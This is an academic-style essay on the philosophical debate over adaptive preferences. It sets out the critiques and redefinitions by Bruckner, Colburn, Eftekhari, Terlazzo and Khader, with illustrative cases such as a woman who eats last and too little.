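# Critiques of the adaptive preference concept: Bruckner, Khader, Terlazzo and the charge of paternalism

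## What adaptive preferences are and why the label is contested

An adaptive preference is a preference for an available option, formed or changed because the person's options were limited. A worker with no prospect of promotion may stop wanting one, and someone who cannot afford to move may come to like staying put. Philosophers and economists who write about poverty and gender inequality mostly discuss more serious cases, in which people seem content with the bad conditions they live in. They disagree about whether anything is wrong with such preferences and, if so, whether the fault lies in the person's reasoning, what the person prefers or the options they had.

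The label is also contested because calling a poor woman's preference adaptive usually means giving it less weight, which critics find insulting or paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with people, or overriding their judgment, for their own good. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Serene Khader and Rosa Terlazzo keep the concept but redefine it, Khader in terms of human flourishing and Terlazzo in terms of autonomy, or self-government.

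### Elster's fox

The term comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who took his model from the fable of the fox and the grapes. A fox who cannot reach some grapes declares them sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Elster used the fable to criticize the kind of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that measure, nobody loses anything if the fox gets no grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will not get them. His preference cannot justify the arrangement that keeps the grapes from him, because that arrangement produced the preference.

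Elster's own definition is narrower than the one given above. Ben Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that, for Elster, the change has to happen "behind the back" of the person. Wanting grapes he cannot get frustrates the fox. They come to look worse to him, without his ever deciding to think less of them, and the frustration goes away. If asked why he does not want them, he would talk about their taste.

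Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people notice the limits on their options and deliberately shape their wants to fit. Jessica Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, gives the example of a fox who tries to cultivate a taste for a sweeter fruit on a lower branch. Elster traces the sour-grapes change to "drives" and character planning to "meta-preferences", which are preferences about what to prefer. He adds that people who adapt unconsciously tend to devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to, while planners more often learn to value what they can have.

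The boundary is hard to draw. Colburn points out that people form most of their preferences without planning them, including the desires for food and sleep, so a lack of conscious control cannot be all that is wrong with adaptive preferences. Meta-preferences can also work unconsciously. In a case Colburn borrows from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife wants to have only obedient desires and so, without noticing, suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Elster holds that the sour-grapes process damages autonomy, but he treats autonomy as a "mere residual", or what is left after removing the desires with bad origins. Colburn objects that this cannot explain what makes the origins bad. He argues that the fault is covert influence, which means that the preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox meets this condition because he could hardly go on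 believing that the grapes are sour once he saw that he believes it only because they hang too high.

### From grapes to deprivation

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen applied the problem to poverty. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but made content by religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen denies that this person is doing well just because he is happy. He adds that the downtrodden come to "lack the courage to desire" things that luckier people want with easy confidence, and that fulfilling such "disciplined desires" is no sign of great success. Sen thinks the deprived have lost hope but may still value the things they have stopped desiring. He argues that the strength of a desire is distorted evidence of how well someone lives, especially when we compare people in different positions.

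In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen applied this to families that give women less food and medical care than men. A woman who thinks only of the family's welfare helps keep that division going, and Sen calls the underdog in such an order "an implicit accomplice". But cutting desires down to what seems feasible "would make good sense", he writes, because it spares people disappointment, even though it does nothing for their undernourishment.

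Begon recounts Sen's best-known figures. In 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, against 48.5 per cent of widowers, although malnutrition and related illnesses were more common among the widows. A health service that allocated care by complaints would have directed it to the men. The figures show a gap between complaint and condition, but they don't show whether the widows expected little, put others first or saw no use in complaining. Much of the later dispute is about differences of this sort.

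The most discussed individual case is the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of Jayamma, who carried bricks at an Indian kiln. H. E. Baber (2017) quotes it at length in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma did not protest against this or against the unequal sharing of income at home. She assumed that this was how things were and would be, and did not waste energy being upset. She seemed to Nussbaum to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. Nussbaum also met women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished, had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor.

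Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that satisfied preferences are a poor measure of justice. If contentment determined what people are owed, a society could reduce what it owes the poor by teaching them to expect less. They proposed looking instead at capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. Nussbaum listed central capabilities that she argued governments should make available to everyone, including people who are satisfied without them, though people may then choose not to use them.

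Nussbaum did not think that adaptation is always bad. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) discusses one of her examples, a child who wants to fly like a bird and gives up the wish. The child has escaped a lifetime of frustration, and nobody thinks that anything has gone wrong. Yet the process could be exactly the one Elster describes, in which an option is out of reach and the desire for it fades. For Nussbaum, the difference from Jayamma's case is that people have a right to expect certain treatment at work and at home, but not a right to wings. Elster's account therefore needs "a substantive theory of justice and central goods" to distinguish harmless adaptations from troubling ones. This addition settles the child's case but creates a new dispute about who decides which goods are central.

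### Four possible defects

Calling a preference "adaptive" can express at least four criticisms, and a preference may deserve one without the others. The preference may be irrational, for example because it rests on a belief the person holds only for comfort. It may not be autonomous, meaning that it is not really the person's own. It may be a preference for something bad for the person, such as too little food. Or the person may have formed it under unjust conditions, regardless of what it is for or how well they reasoned.

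Begon's examples distinguish some of these. The fox deceives himself and would be better off if he wanted the grapes and got them, but he has no claim to them, so justice is not at stake. Begon calls his preference "well-being adaptive". A malnourished widow who gives her food to her children may be reasoning well, because she may care more about them than about herself or expect to depend on them later. Her preference then serves her interests as well as her circumstances allow, but a government can't infer from it how much food she is entitled to. Begon calls this preference "justice adaptive".

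Philosophers use the word "autonomy" in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes procedural from substantive accounts. On a procedural account, a preference's autonomy depends on how the person formed it or reflected on it, whatever its content. Friedman's version requires reflective endorsement. A woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms that she has thought about and really cares about can be choosing autonomously, though Friedman ranks her choice as less autonomous than a rejection of those norms. Substantive accounts add a requirement about value. On the strong form, nobody can autonomously prefer subservience. Weaker forms leave the content of the preference open but require, for instance, that the person respect herself.

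Each approach has a known problem. A procedural account has trouble explaining what is wrong when someone endorses a degrading norm on reflection because she absorbed it so well in childhood. A substantive account can explain this, but it comes close to treating people as autonomous only when they choose correctly.

### The charge of paternalism

Critics object to the label for different reasons. In *Minds of Their Own*, Uma Narayan (2002) objects to two stereotypes in discussions of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" suffers oppression entirely against her will, while the "dupe of patriarchy" goes along with it because she accepts the norms behind it. Narayan's counterexample is a community of Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They acknowledge that seclusion restricts their education and movement and makes them depend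 on men, but they also see benefits, including a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. They are not dupes, because they recognize both the drawbacks and the benefits of the practice.

Narayan accordingly sets a low bar for autonomy. She counts a choice as autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and is not literally coerced by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that such a thin standard may be suitable for deciding when state interference is permissible, but objects that it overlooks what oppressive norms do to people who are neither impaired nor under threat. The Pirzadi show that a woman can knowingly comply with such norms, but not that every woman who complies has weighed the matter as they have.

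Baber thinks the usual diagnosis gets the facts wrong. She distinguishes desire, a felt craving, from preference, a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information. People can get rid of a craving and keep the preference. Baber, on a diet, no longer craves cheese, but she would gladly eat it if it did not make her gain weight. On this reading, Jayamma would readily take a better job. She has looked at the lives of women like her, judged correctly that protest would achieve nothing, and spared herself the frustration. Another of Nussbaum's subjects, Vasanti, stayed for years with a violent husband because she expected to end up homeless if she left, not because she liked the marriage. She left when it turned out that her family would take her back.

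For contrast, Baber cites the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, some of whom defended their captors and did not take the chance to escape. Their preferences really had changed. She believes this is rare among deprived women, most of whom need better options, and information about them, more than they need anyone to correct their preferences.

Baber's argument is strongest for Vasanti, whose later choice supports it. Jayamma was never offered a better job, which would have tested the argument in her case. Baber criticises Nussbaum for speculating about Jayamma's state of mind, but Baber's own ranking of Jayamma's preferences is also a reconstruction. The argument also depends partly on how Baber defines a preference. If people already prefer whatever they would choose with full information, then information can only reveal preferences they already had. This affects how we interpret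 the surveys Baber cites, in which the share of Nigerian women who said that it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suggests that many women in such surveys were reporting the local code, and that education taught them that a code can be wrong, but it is equally plausible that some of them changed their minds.

Begon reports the worry that theorists who set aside the preferences of oppressed people as unreliable seem to treat those people as irrational, or as "defective agents", and so exclude groups that already have little say. This matters for Nussbaum's theory because she hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list of central capabilities. If only those who value the items on the list count as reliable judges of it, agreement is too easy to reach. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises this objection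 on behalf of disabled people who value their lives as they are.

Begon replies that a preference formed without any experience of an opportunity is weak evidence about whether people are entitled to that opportunity, however well the person reasons. This avoids insulting the person's rationality but still partly excludes them, since someone who has never had the opportunity has no say in whether it belongs on the list of entitlements.

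It also matters whether someone who criticises a preference goes on to label the person or to intervene. A doctor who thinks a patient eats too little has judged a preference, or at least its object. Calling the patient a dupe labels her as a person, and the doctor would need evidence about her reasoning and history that no medical examination supplies. Intervening could mean anything from offering food or information to forcing her to eat. A government can also intervene without labelling anyone, for instance by protecting a woman from a violent husband. Ruling out force does not fully answer the complaint, however. Terlazzo argues that a state can fail to respect people even when it coerces nobody, by refusing to recognise their preferences as valuable.

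### One meal, three versions

Women who go short of food so that others can eat are a recurring example in this literature. The illustration that follows builds on that example and on Begon's contrast between a member of a religious order who chose an austere life from among alternatives and a woman in a patriarchal society who prefers the same lack of comforts.

A woman cooks for her household, eats after everyone else and gets too little to stay healthy. She says she prefers it this way. Her portions and the harm to her health are the same in every version of this example.

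- **Version A.** Her husband would beat her if she took a full share. She would rather be hungry than beaten, and without the threat she would eat as much as the others.
- **Version B.** Nobody threatens her. She has always believed that she deserves less than the rest of the family, and she would turn down a larger portion if someone offered it.
- **Version C.** She ate equal meals for years and could do so again tomorrow. She took up eating last, and eating little, as a religious practice, and she keeps to it knowing what it does to her health.

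## Whether adaptive preferences are irrational or bad for the person

In all three versions of the meal, the woman eats too little to stay healthy, so her preference is in one sense bad for her each time, but it does not follow that she reasons badly. A person can also benefit from reasoning badly. For example, a smoker who can no longer afford cigarettes might decide, without evidence, that they always tasted foul. He has deceived himself, but the self-deception is good for his health. Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are both rational and worth pursuing.

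### Bruckner's presumption

His argument from 2009 has four steps:

1. Ordinary preferences give people defeasible reasons for action, meaning reasons that hold unless something outweighs or cancels them.
2. Circumstances and past choices shape nearly all preferences, including those that nobody questions.
3. The influence of limited options is therefore not enough to discredit a preference, and we should presume that an adaptive preference is as rational as any other.
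4. The presumption fails if the person would not endorse the preference on reflection.

Bruckner assumes that wanting something gives a person a reason to get it, as a wish for coffee is a reason to get some even if a doctor's warning outweighs it. He acknowledges that this assumption is controversial. Some philosophers deny that a sudden urge to drink cyanide gives a person any reason to drink it. If they are right, wanting something does not always supply a reason, and a critic could argue that the wish to go hungry doesn't supply one either.

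The philosopher Ann Levey gives two examples of how history shapes preferences. She loves meatloaf because her mother's was excellent, and she dislikes high heels and make-up because her brothers ridiculed her early attempts at them. Levey calls such preferences adaptive. Bruckner reserves the term for preferences that respond to what a person can get, but he also relies on the fact that history shapes preferences. That fact puts the burden of proof on critics of adaptive preferences, but it doesn't show that adaptation is harmless. Hypnosis also shapes preferences, and few people would presume in its favour. Much therefore depends on whether the endorsement condition can identify the bad cases.

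Suppose a school-leaver wants to be a doctor, cannot get into medical school and trains as a nurse. She may come to think less of medicine, which Bruckner calls downgrading, or more of nursing, which he calls upgrading. Either change brings her preferences into line with her option set, the alternatives she can attain. This benefits her, because otherwise she would go on wanting something she will never have and might spend years on hopeless applications. The charge of irrationality rests on the fact that this benefit comes from having the new preference and is no evidence that medicine is a worse career than she used to think.

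Bruckner leaves out preferences that change because of a false belief about the options. In the usual telling of the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. That is an ordinary factual mistake, which a fox who could reach the grapes might also make. On another reading, the fox's tastes change, so that the grapes are now too sour for him, however sour they actually are. Bruckner thinks the traditional moral, that we easily despise what we cannot get, supports this reading. We can test whether adaptation itself is a fault only if the fox's tastes change, because he then has his facts right.

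One objection to Bruckner is that people's talents help determine which aims are worthy of them, so someone who aims very low to avoid frustration wastes her life. Bruckner resists this, holding that the person's own appraisal distinguishes the adaptive preferences worth pursuing from the rest.

### Testing endorsement on the three meals

The endorsement condition gives clear answers in versions A and C. On reflection, the woman in version A would endorse her choice to go hungry rather than be beaten. She would not endorse eating little for its own sake, but she has never preferred that, and her preference for a full meal has not adapted. Her husband's conduct is what needs to change, and judging her rational does not excuse it.

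The woman in version C knows the alternatives from experience, understands how fasting harms her health and approves of what she is doing. Her preference passes the test, but it is not an adaptive preference, because she could go back to equal meals tomorrow. Anyone who thinks health is good for people whether or not they want it will still say that her fasting is bad for her.

Version B is harder. The woman thinks she deserves less than the others, and she would judge her preference by that same belief. If someone asks her to consider whether she should eat more, she will conclude that she should not. A defender of Bruckner might try to set her case aside as one of false belief, like the sour grapes. But her mistake is about her own standing, not about the food. Tasting a grape would be enough to settle whether the grapes are sour, but a critic who says she is wrong about her standing has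 to rely on a moral claim that she rejects.

Bruckner admits that his notion of reflection is incomplete. Some reflection is too weak to count, since people can reflectively endorse circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Requiring critical reflection with full information about all the relevant alternatives would demand too much. He leaves the right standard between these extremes for later work, so his account doesn't settle version B. The woman's preference in that version survives a little thought, but nobody knows whether it would survive unlimited thought.

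Many philosophers would idealize further than Bruckner does. Subjectivists about well-being hold that something is good for a person to the extent that she favours it, and most of them count only what she would favour under ideal conditions, partly because oppression distorts what people actually favour. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues against using ideal conditions, of autonomy or anything else, to erase or replace adaptive attitudes. Version B shows one danger of doing so. A theorist who keeps improving the imagined woman until she asks for a full plate may learn only what the theorist thinks she should want.

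### Hidden causes

Colburn's appeal to covert influence yields a test that does not depend on what an idealized person would want. Colburn (2015) restated the idea more exactly in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, where an explanation of a preference is covert if it meets three conditions. First, some set of facts, together with general laws such as those of psychology, guarantees that the person has the preference. Second, she does not believe all of those facts. Third, she could not come to believe them while they remained the explanation.

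Colburn sees nothing wrong with a preference merely because the person doesn't know why he has it. Someone may wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis and have no idea why, perhaps because he saw a photograph of the mountain a few days earlier. Remembering the photograph need not spoil the wish. By contrast, if a cult hypnotizes a man into giving it all his money and staying ignorant of the reason, the hypnosis works only if he doesn't find out about it.

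Colburn also uses a well-known story about a New Jersey cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice. The marketing researcher behind the story later admitted to faking it. Suppose a viewer wants ice cream and then learns about the advertisements. Her wish may disappear, persist as a craving that she disowns, or persist because she finds other good reasons for eating ice cream. In the last case, Colburn thinks the advertisements were probably not the real explanation for her wish.

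Colburn also holds that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. People have a certain authority over what makes their own lives go well, and he thinks they lose it when the reasons they sincerely give for a preference don't explain it. In one of his examples, a working-class student says he doesn't want to go to university because there is no point in learning for its own sake. His teachers attribute his preference to his parents' incomprehension and lack of ambition. Stupid or malicious preferences can pass this test, provided the person can see where they came from.

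Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, had already answered the earlier version of the argument, denying that Colburn had shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. He distinguishes causal reasons, which explain how a preference came about, from justificatory reasons, which count in its favour. He also points out that what first causes a preference may differ from what sustains it. The advertisements may have started the viewer's wish for ice cream, but if she likes the taste, she has a good reason to buy some.

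Bruckner seems right about this case, because what the viewer learns during the interval cannot change what made her want ice cream before it. Colburn's claim that the advertisements were not the real explanation is more plausible as a claim about why she still wants ice cream, but on that reading her preference is unobjectionable on both views.

Bruckner and Colburn still disagree only about preferences that a person would repudiate on learning their cause, and even there their views are close. Bruckner considers a further condition, that the person would repudiate the preference in this way, and he sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to it. He also writes that if he were revising his 2009 paper, he would say more explicitly that people must reflect on the process that formed a preference as well as on its content.

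The amendment helps with some women in version B's position. One who realizes that her family fed girls less to save money may stop believing that she deserves less. Another may realize the same thing but reply that her parents taught her many true things and that this was one of them. Because she keeps the preference knowing its cause, it passes both philosophers' tests. Yet her upbringing may have affected her more deeply than it affected the woman who changed her mind.

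### Unavailability as a bad reason

Seena Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational, a charge Bruckner rejects. On Eftekhari's account, people choosing between options compare them on particular criteria, such as a car's fuel use or interior, and also make an overall judgment, which can include other considerations, such as long-term plans. Eftekhari accepts that an option's unavailability can count in the overall judgment, but thinks it is an error to let unavailability change how one rates the option on a particular criterion or how much that criterion matters.

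Suppose a buyer with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior, then finds that the efficient car is not for sale. It may be sensible to buy the elegant car, but not to decide that fuel efficiency was never so important, because the commute that justified the ranking is as long as before. Eftekhari makes the same point about an option's qualities, which do not change because someone cannot have it. An option's unavailability is the wrong sort of reason to revise a judgment about its qualities or about how much those qualities matter.

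This challenges Bruckner's appeal to frustration. The school-leaver who cannot study medicine has good reason to stop dwelling on it, but no new reason to think that doctors do less good than she believed. If she downgrades medicine because she now thinks doctors do less good, she makes the error. Upgrading is easier to defend. A few years on the wards may teach her things about nursing that she could not have known at school, so she likes the work more because she understands it better.

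The diagnosis is also limited to preferences that rest on reasons, and many tastes do not. It requires, too, that the person revised an earlier judgment for no good reason. The woman in version B has always believed that she deserves less, so her reasoning may never have gone wrong. She is an imagined case, and real ones may be hard to identify. Citing Khader, Eftekhari cautions against assuming that oppressed women who place little value on education have come to feel inferior, since many of them compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth.

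### Does adaptation itself matter?

Eftekhari offers this account partly as an answer to the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences are a red herring. Dorsey takes no position on whether the standard examples are troubling, but claims that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Anyone who disagrees must explain why these preferences are worse than all the others that chance has shaped, and adaptation itself must be part of the explanation.

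A preference may be both adaptive and bad without being bad because it is adaptive. Similarly, a Chevrolet with failing brakes is dangerous because of its brakes, not because it is a Chevrolet. A Ford with the same brakes would be no safer, and many Chevrolets have good brakes.

Adaptive preferences can be compared with preferences that arise by chance. Suppose a girl wants to play the trumpet, but the school band has only a trombone left. She takes it, and after a year she prefers it. Her friend also prefers the trombone, because an uncle happened to own one. It is hard to see why anyone should think less of the first girl's preference because it began with a shortage.

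Several explanations of the defect face problems here. If the defect in preferring too little food is malnutrition, it is also present in version C, where the woman has every option. If the defect is covert influence, hypnosis shares it without any shortage of options, and some people adapt openly. Bruckner reports a referee's remark that he and Colburn were no longer discussing adaptive preferences once they restricted the subject to covert influences. Bruckner suggests reading Colburn more charitably, as explaining what is wrong with some adaptive preferences but not all.

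Eftekhari's account does better, because it locates the person's mistake in treating unavailability as a reason. It also explains why the trombonist doesn't make this mistake. She came to like the trombone by playing it, and need not have changed her mind about trumpets. But the account achieves this by covering fewer cases, and it may miss lifelong deprivation, the case that worried Sen and Nussbaum most.

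Dorsey's demand is fair, but the comparison with the car could mislead. Adaptation could matter only in combination with something else, such as harm or injustice, just as drinking and driving may each be harmless but are dangerous together. Khader and Terlazzo both build their accounts this way. They still have to say what adaptation adds, since a critic can always suggest that the harm or injustice would be bad enough without it.

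Limited options affect what a preference can be used to prove. As Elster pointed out, if an arrangement taught people to want little, their modest wants cannot be used to defend it. Adaptation therefore matters in political argument, but Dorsey could accept this, because the fault lies in how someone uses the preference as evidence, and there may be nothing wrong with the preference itself.

### Bad to form, good to satisfy

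All these arguments are about whether the preference is faulty as it stands. In 2017 Terlazzo argued that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone at one time and good for them later. She relies on transformative experiences, which change people so much that they come to care about different things.

Suppose a young man wants to be a lawyer, but the profession in his town does not admit people from his background, so he becomes a stonemason. Thirty years later he is proud of his skill, most of his friends are masons, and he would not change places with any lawyer. He would have been better off if he had become a lawyer when he was young and grown to love the law. But at forty-eight he is better off carving stone than retraining. Forming a preference for masonry left him worse off than he could have been, but satisfying that preference is now the best thing for him.

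Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended accounts of well-being. The mason's case illustrates how they might. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, he now wants to carve stone. If it consists in enjoyment, he enjoys the work. If some things are good for people regardless of what they want, skill and friendship are likely among them, and he would lose much of both by starting again. Even if carving stone is now good for him, that does not excuse the people who kept him out of the law.

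Over time, people may build an adaptive preference into their identities until it becomes robustly good for them, according to the abstract printed in Virginia Tech's *Rosa Terlazzo Speaks on Adaptive Preference Interventions* (2019). This matters for policy because it challenges the expectation that changing adaptive preferences always helps, which follows from the view that they are always bad for people. The same intervention could benefit those who are just forming the preference and harm those who have lived with it for years. Terlazzo proposes using incentives to balance the interests of the two groups.

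In the mason's town, opening the legal profession and paying for scholarships would help eighteen-year-olds without taking anything from him. Closing the quarry to push people into better careers would harm him and might not help them. Incentives are gentler than closure because he can turn them down, but they could still hurt him if they drew away so many apprentices that the trade died out.

Colburn allows for a similar view in the case of a woman who gives up her ambition to run a company because of sexism at work. He writes that even if interfering now would only make things worse, we can still ask whether her life would have gone better with different preferences or a different workplace. Even when an adult's settled preference is a good reason not to interfere with her, it can be a poor reason to leave the workplace unchanged.

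However, a preference is not always good for a person just because she has held it for a long time. A woman who has eaten last for forty years may have built her identity around serving others, but hunger harms her body as much as it ever did. She could benefit from better nourishment and still be hurt by hearing that her life's work was a mistake. More nourishing food in the same portions would help her without her having to give anything up. Her daughters, who may not yet have learned to expect less, have more to gain from a direct challenge to the custom.

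## Khader's account: preferences that conflict with basic flourishing

Khader (2011) writes mainly for development agencies and other public institutions, which have to decide, for example, whether to bring better food to a woman who has eaten last for forty years or to challenge the custom behind her hunger. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she argues that these institutions should start from how a preference affects a person's life, without assuming that the person reasons badly. Khader therefore drops Elster's requirements that the change in preference be irrational and unconscious and that the person downgrade what she cannot have.

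### The definition

Khader's subject is the inappropriately adaptive preference, which meets three conditions:

1. It conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, a minimal level of objective well-being that includes such things as adequate food, health and safety.
2. The person formed it under conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might change it if she examined it critically and lived under better conditions.

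Khader's appeal to flourishing makes her a perfectionist, someone who holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Marie-Pier Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, traces the idea to Aristotle and connects it with the claim that people naturally tend towards flourishing. That tendency explains why Khader expects persuasion to work. If people already lean towards health and safety, an institution can appeal to something they care about and need not force them.

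Khader writes that people form these preferences "under" bad conditions and avoids saying that the conditions cause them. The philosopher Ann Cudd, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Khader does not want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. But the looser wording also covers preferences that arise under bad conditions by coincidence. Suppose a young man in a district without a clinic climbs cliffs without a rope because he loves heights. He formed a dangerous preference under bad conditions, but the conditions had nothing to do with it. Khader's definition still excludes him if a clinic and a good job would leave him as fond of heights as before, because it requires that he might change.

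Khader turned to causal language in *Must Theorising about Adaptive Preferences Deny Women's Agency?* (2012), which defines an adaptive preference as one that is incompatible with the person's basic welfare and "causally related to the conditions of oppression under which it formed". A preference is causally related in this sense if, for example, it would disappear if she had better conditions or knew more of the facts, including moral facts. The climber is no longer a counterexample, because oppression did not cause his love of heights. But the 2012 wording may also exclude people whose deprivation comes from drought rather than oppression, whom the 2011 definition covers.

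The requirement about change also exists in two forms. One concerns whether the person might change her preference. The other, as Lemay quotes it, is that we do not think she would have formed it under good conditions. The two forms give different results for the woman who has eaten last for forty years. She might never have come to prefer eating last if she had been given equal meals as a girl, but by now perhaps no argument or full plate would change her mind. The first form excludes the most deeply rooted preferences, although they are among the most worrying. The second includes hers, but an agency using it would not learn whether talking to her will help. Both forms depend on what "we" believe, so an agency can apply either in good faith and be wrong.

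### Three ways to misread a preference

Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make when they look for adaptive preferences. Cudd found this part of Khader's book very illuminating, although she disagrees with Khader's definition of adaptive preferences.

Khader describes a mistake she calls "psychologizing the structural", in which an observer sees someone making the best of a bad situation and concludes that she wants what she has. But a choice shows only how a person ranks the options available to her. Baber's reading of Jayamma, the brick carrier who did not protest, relies on the same point.

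Another mistake is to overlook that bad conditions can force people to give up one part of flourishing to keep another. In Khader's example, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the danger of HIV. She accepts the risk because refusing would anger him and she could lose her income and physical safety, not because she is indifferent to her health or unable to stand up for herself.

Cudd finds the example odd because the woman could be weighing a single good, physical security, and choosing to die later of HIV rather than risk an earlier death from starvation or assault. The criticism is fair, but it does not affect Khader's warning, because even on Cudd's reading, the woman understands her position better than the observer does. A case that Lemay takes from the political scientist Brooke Ackerly fits the warning better. Nussbaum thought that women in a Bangladeshi community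 stayed away from a literacy programme because they did not value education. Ackerly's fieldwork indicated that they did value it, but were giving up their own education to put their children's first and make the family more secure.

Khader also warns against "confusing difference with deprivation", that is, failing to recognise an unfamiliar way of life as a good one. An aid worker who finds three generations sharing two rooms may see only overcrowding, while the family may value living together.

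### The three meals again

Saying that the woman in version A, who fears a beating, prefers small meals would treat a structural problem as a psychological one. Khader allows that a rational choice can still come from an inappropriately adaptive preference, and she recommends that institutions change only the conditions in such cases. Cudd asks why we should then call the preference adaptive, when nothing is wrong with it and the problem lies in the choice. Version A supports Cudd, since the woman never stopped preferring a full meal and an agency therefore has no preference to correct.

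Version B, in which the woman believes that she deserves less, is close to Khader's paradigm case. Lemay reports that in 2013 Khader distinguished people who have internalised their oppression from those who follow an oppressive norm while remaining critical of it, those who trade one value for another, and those who lack information. Khader thinks that full internalisation may be rare, and Lemay illustrates it with a woman who eats less than her husband because she feels unworthy of the food. Version B was unsettled under Bruckner's test of reflective endorsement, but Khader can classify it without knowing how much reflection the woman's belief would survive. The portions harm her, she learned to accept them in a household that undervalued her, and she might think differently in another household.

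The woman in version C took up fasting under good conditions, so her preference is not inappropriately adaptive, however much it harms her health.

### Why Khader rejects the language of autonomy

Khader (2009) argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good, rather than a test of autonomy, which the woman in version B might seem to fail. She acknowledges the appeal of identifying bad preferences by how people formed them, since we would not have to take sides about what makes a life good. But drawing on cases from development practice, she argues that these procedural accounts pick out the wrong preferences by our own intuitions and give institutions poor guidance.

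In her 2011 book, Khader rejects three procedural accounts of autonomy, each as implausible, unsuited to development work or morally objectionable. She rejects substantive accounts because they would encourage institutions to tell people to abandon their systems of value. She also fears that if poor women are thought to lack autonomy, officials may feel entitled to decide for them. Lemay quotes her as writing that deprivation does not necessarily make someone "irrational or unworthy of being consulted about her good".

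Khader also argues that people with these preferences fail to want what is good for them only in some respects. A woman who thinks she deserves less food may still bargain hard at the market and insist on sending her daughters to school. An agency can build on this, since she already claims some of what she is owed. Khader attributes the view that the failure is general to Nussbaum, Sen and the philosopher Anita Superson. Cudd agrees that the failure is selective but doubts that these three had missed this.

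Cudd mainly objects to the form of Khader's argument about autonomy, which she says draws a "metaphysical conclusion from moral or pragmatic premises". Telling people to give up part of their culture may be disrespectful or useless, but it does not follow that the preferences they formed within that culture are autonomous. Similarly, a frightened patient may be confused even if his doctor has excellent reasons not to tell him so. Cudd grants that she is simplifying.

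The objection defeats any argument that a diagnosis is false because it has bad effects. It does not affect Khader's claim that procedural accounts pick out the wrong preferences, since that claim does not depend on respect or usefulness. Khader can also reply that she is choosing a concept for institutions to use, which makes its effects relevant. But she cannot use this reply to show that the woman in version B is fully autonomous.

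David Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals*, defends the position that Khader wants to avoid. He argues that adaptive preferences have an autonomy deficit when injustice has causally shaped them. This deficit, he says, affects how much a person benefits from satisfying the preference and how strong the reasons against interfering are. Because the deficit depends on the injustice behind a preference, Enoch need not say that the person reasons poorly. But Khader's practical worry remains, because an official who accepts Enoch's argument has less reason not to interfere.

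### What lay people think

Arguments that appeal to intuition may depend on whose intuitions they use. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Prinz and colleagues (2024) surveyed lay people about a short story in which a woman endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted her attitudes, yet they tended to regard her as rational and free and her attitude as a reflection of who she was. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Judgments varied with respondents' gender and political orientation, but changing the story's cultural setting made no difference.

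These findings challenge philosophers who treat it as obvious that a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational or lack autonomy. The result on culture is also relevant to Narayan's complaint that Western feminists exaggerate constraint in other cultures and choice in their own. The lay respondents did not show this pattern in this case, but the theorists and agencies she had in mind may still do so.

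A survey cannot establish whether the woman is free. Respondents may have meant only that nobody was holding her captive, and she could still seriously lack autonomy in a philosopher's sense. Some may have called her free because they held her responsible for staying, and since respondents tended to blame her, their view may not be respectful. We also can't infer much about hunger or schooling from a single story about violence. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, note that researchers have responded to the limitations of vignettes and surveys by trying other methods, including measures of behaviour and open-ended questions. Open-ended questions could show what people mean when they call the woman free.

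### Deliberative perfectionism

Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. An agency begins with an idea of flourishing that is vague enough for people from many cultures to accept and doesn't depend on any particular religious or metaphysical doctrine. Khader wants this idea to come from actual discussion across cultures.

Suppose a health worker using this idea notices that a woman is badly underweight and always eats last. The health worker can only suspect an adaptive preference, because the woman may be afraid, saving food for a sick child, or fasting.

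The next step is to talk with her and others in the community about what a good life involves for them and what stands in its way. The discussion can correct the health worker's views as well as the woman's, and it adds local detail to the vague idea of flourishing. They decide together what to change only after this discussion. If the problem is a violent husband or a shortage of food, they work on that. If it is the woman's belief that she deserves less, they may try to change the belief, preferably by appealing to other things she values.

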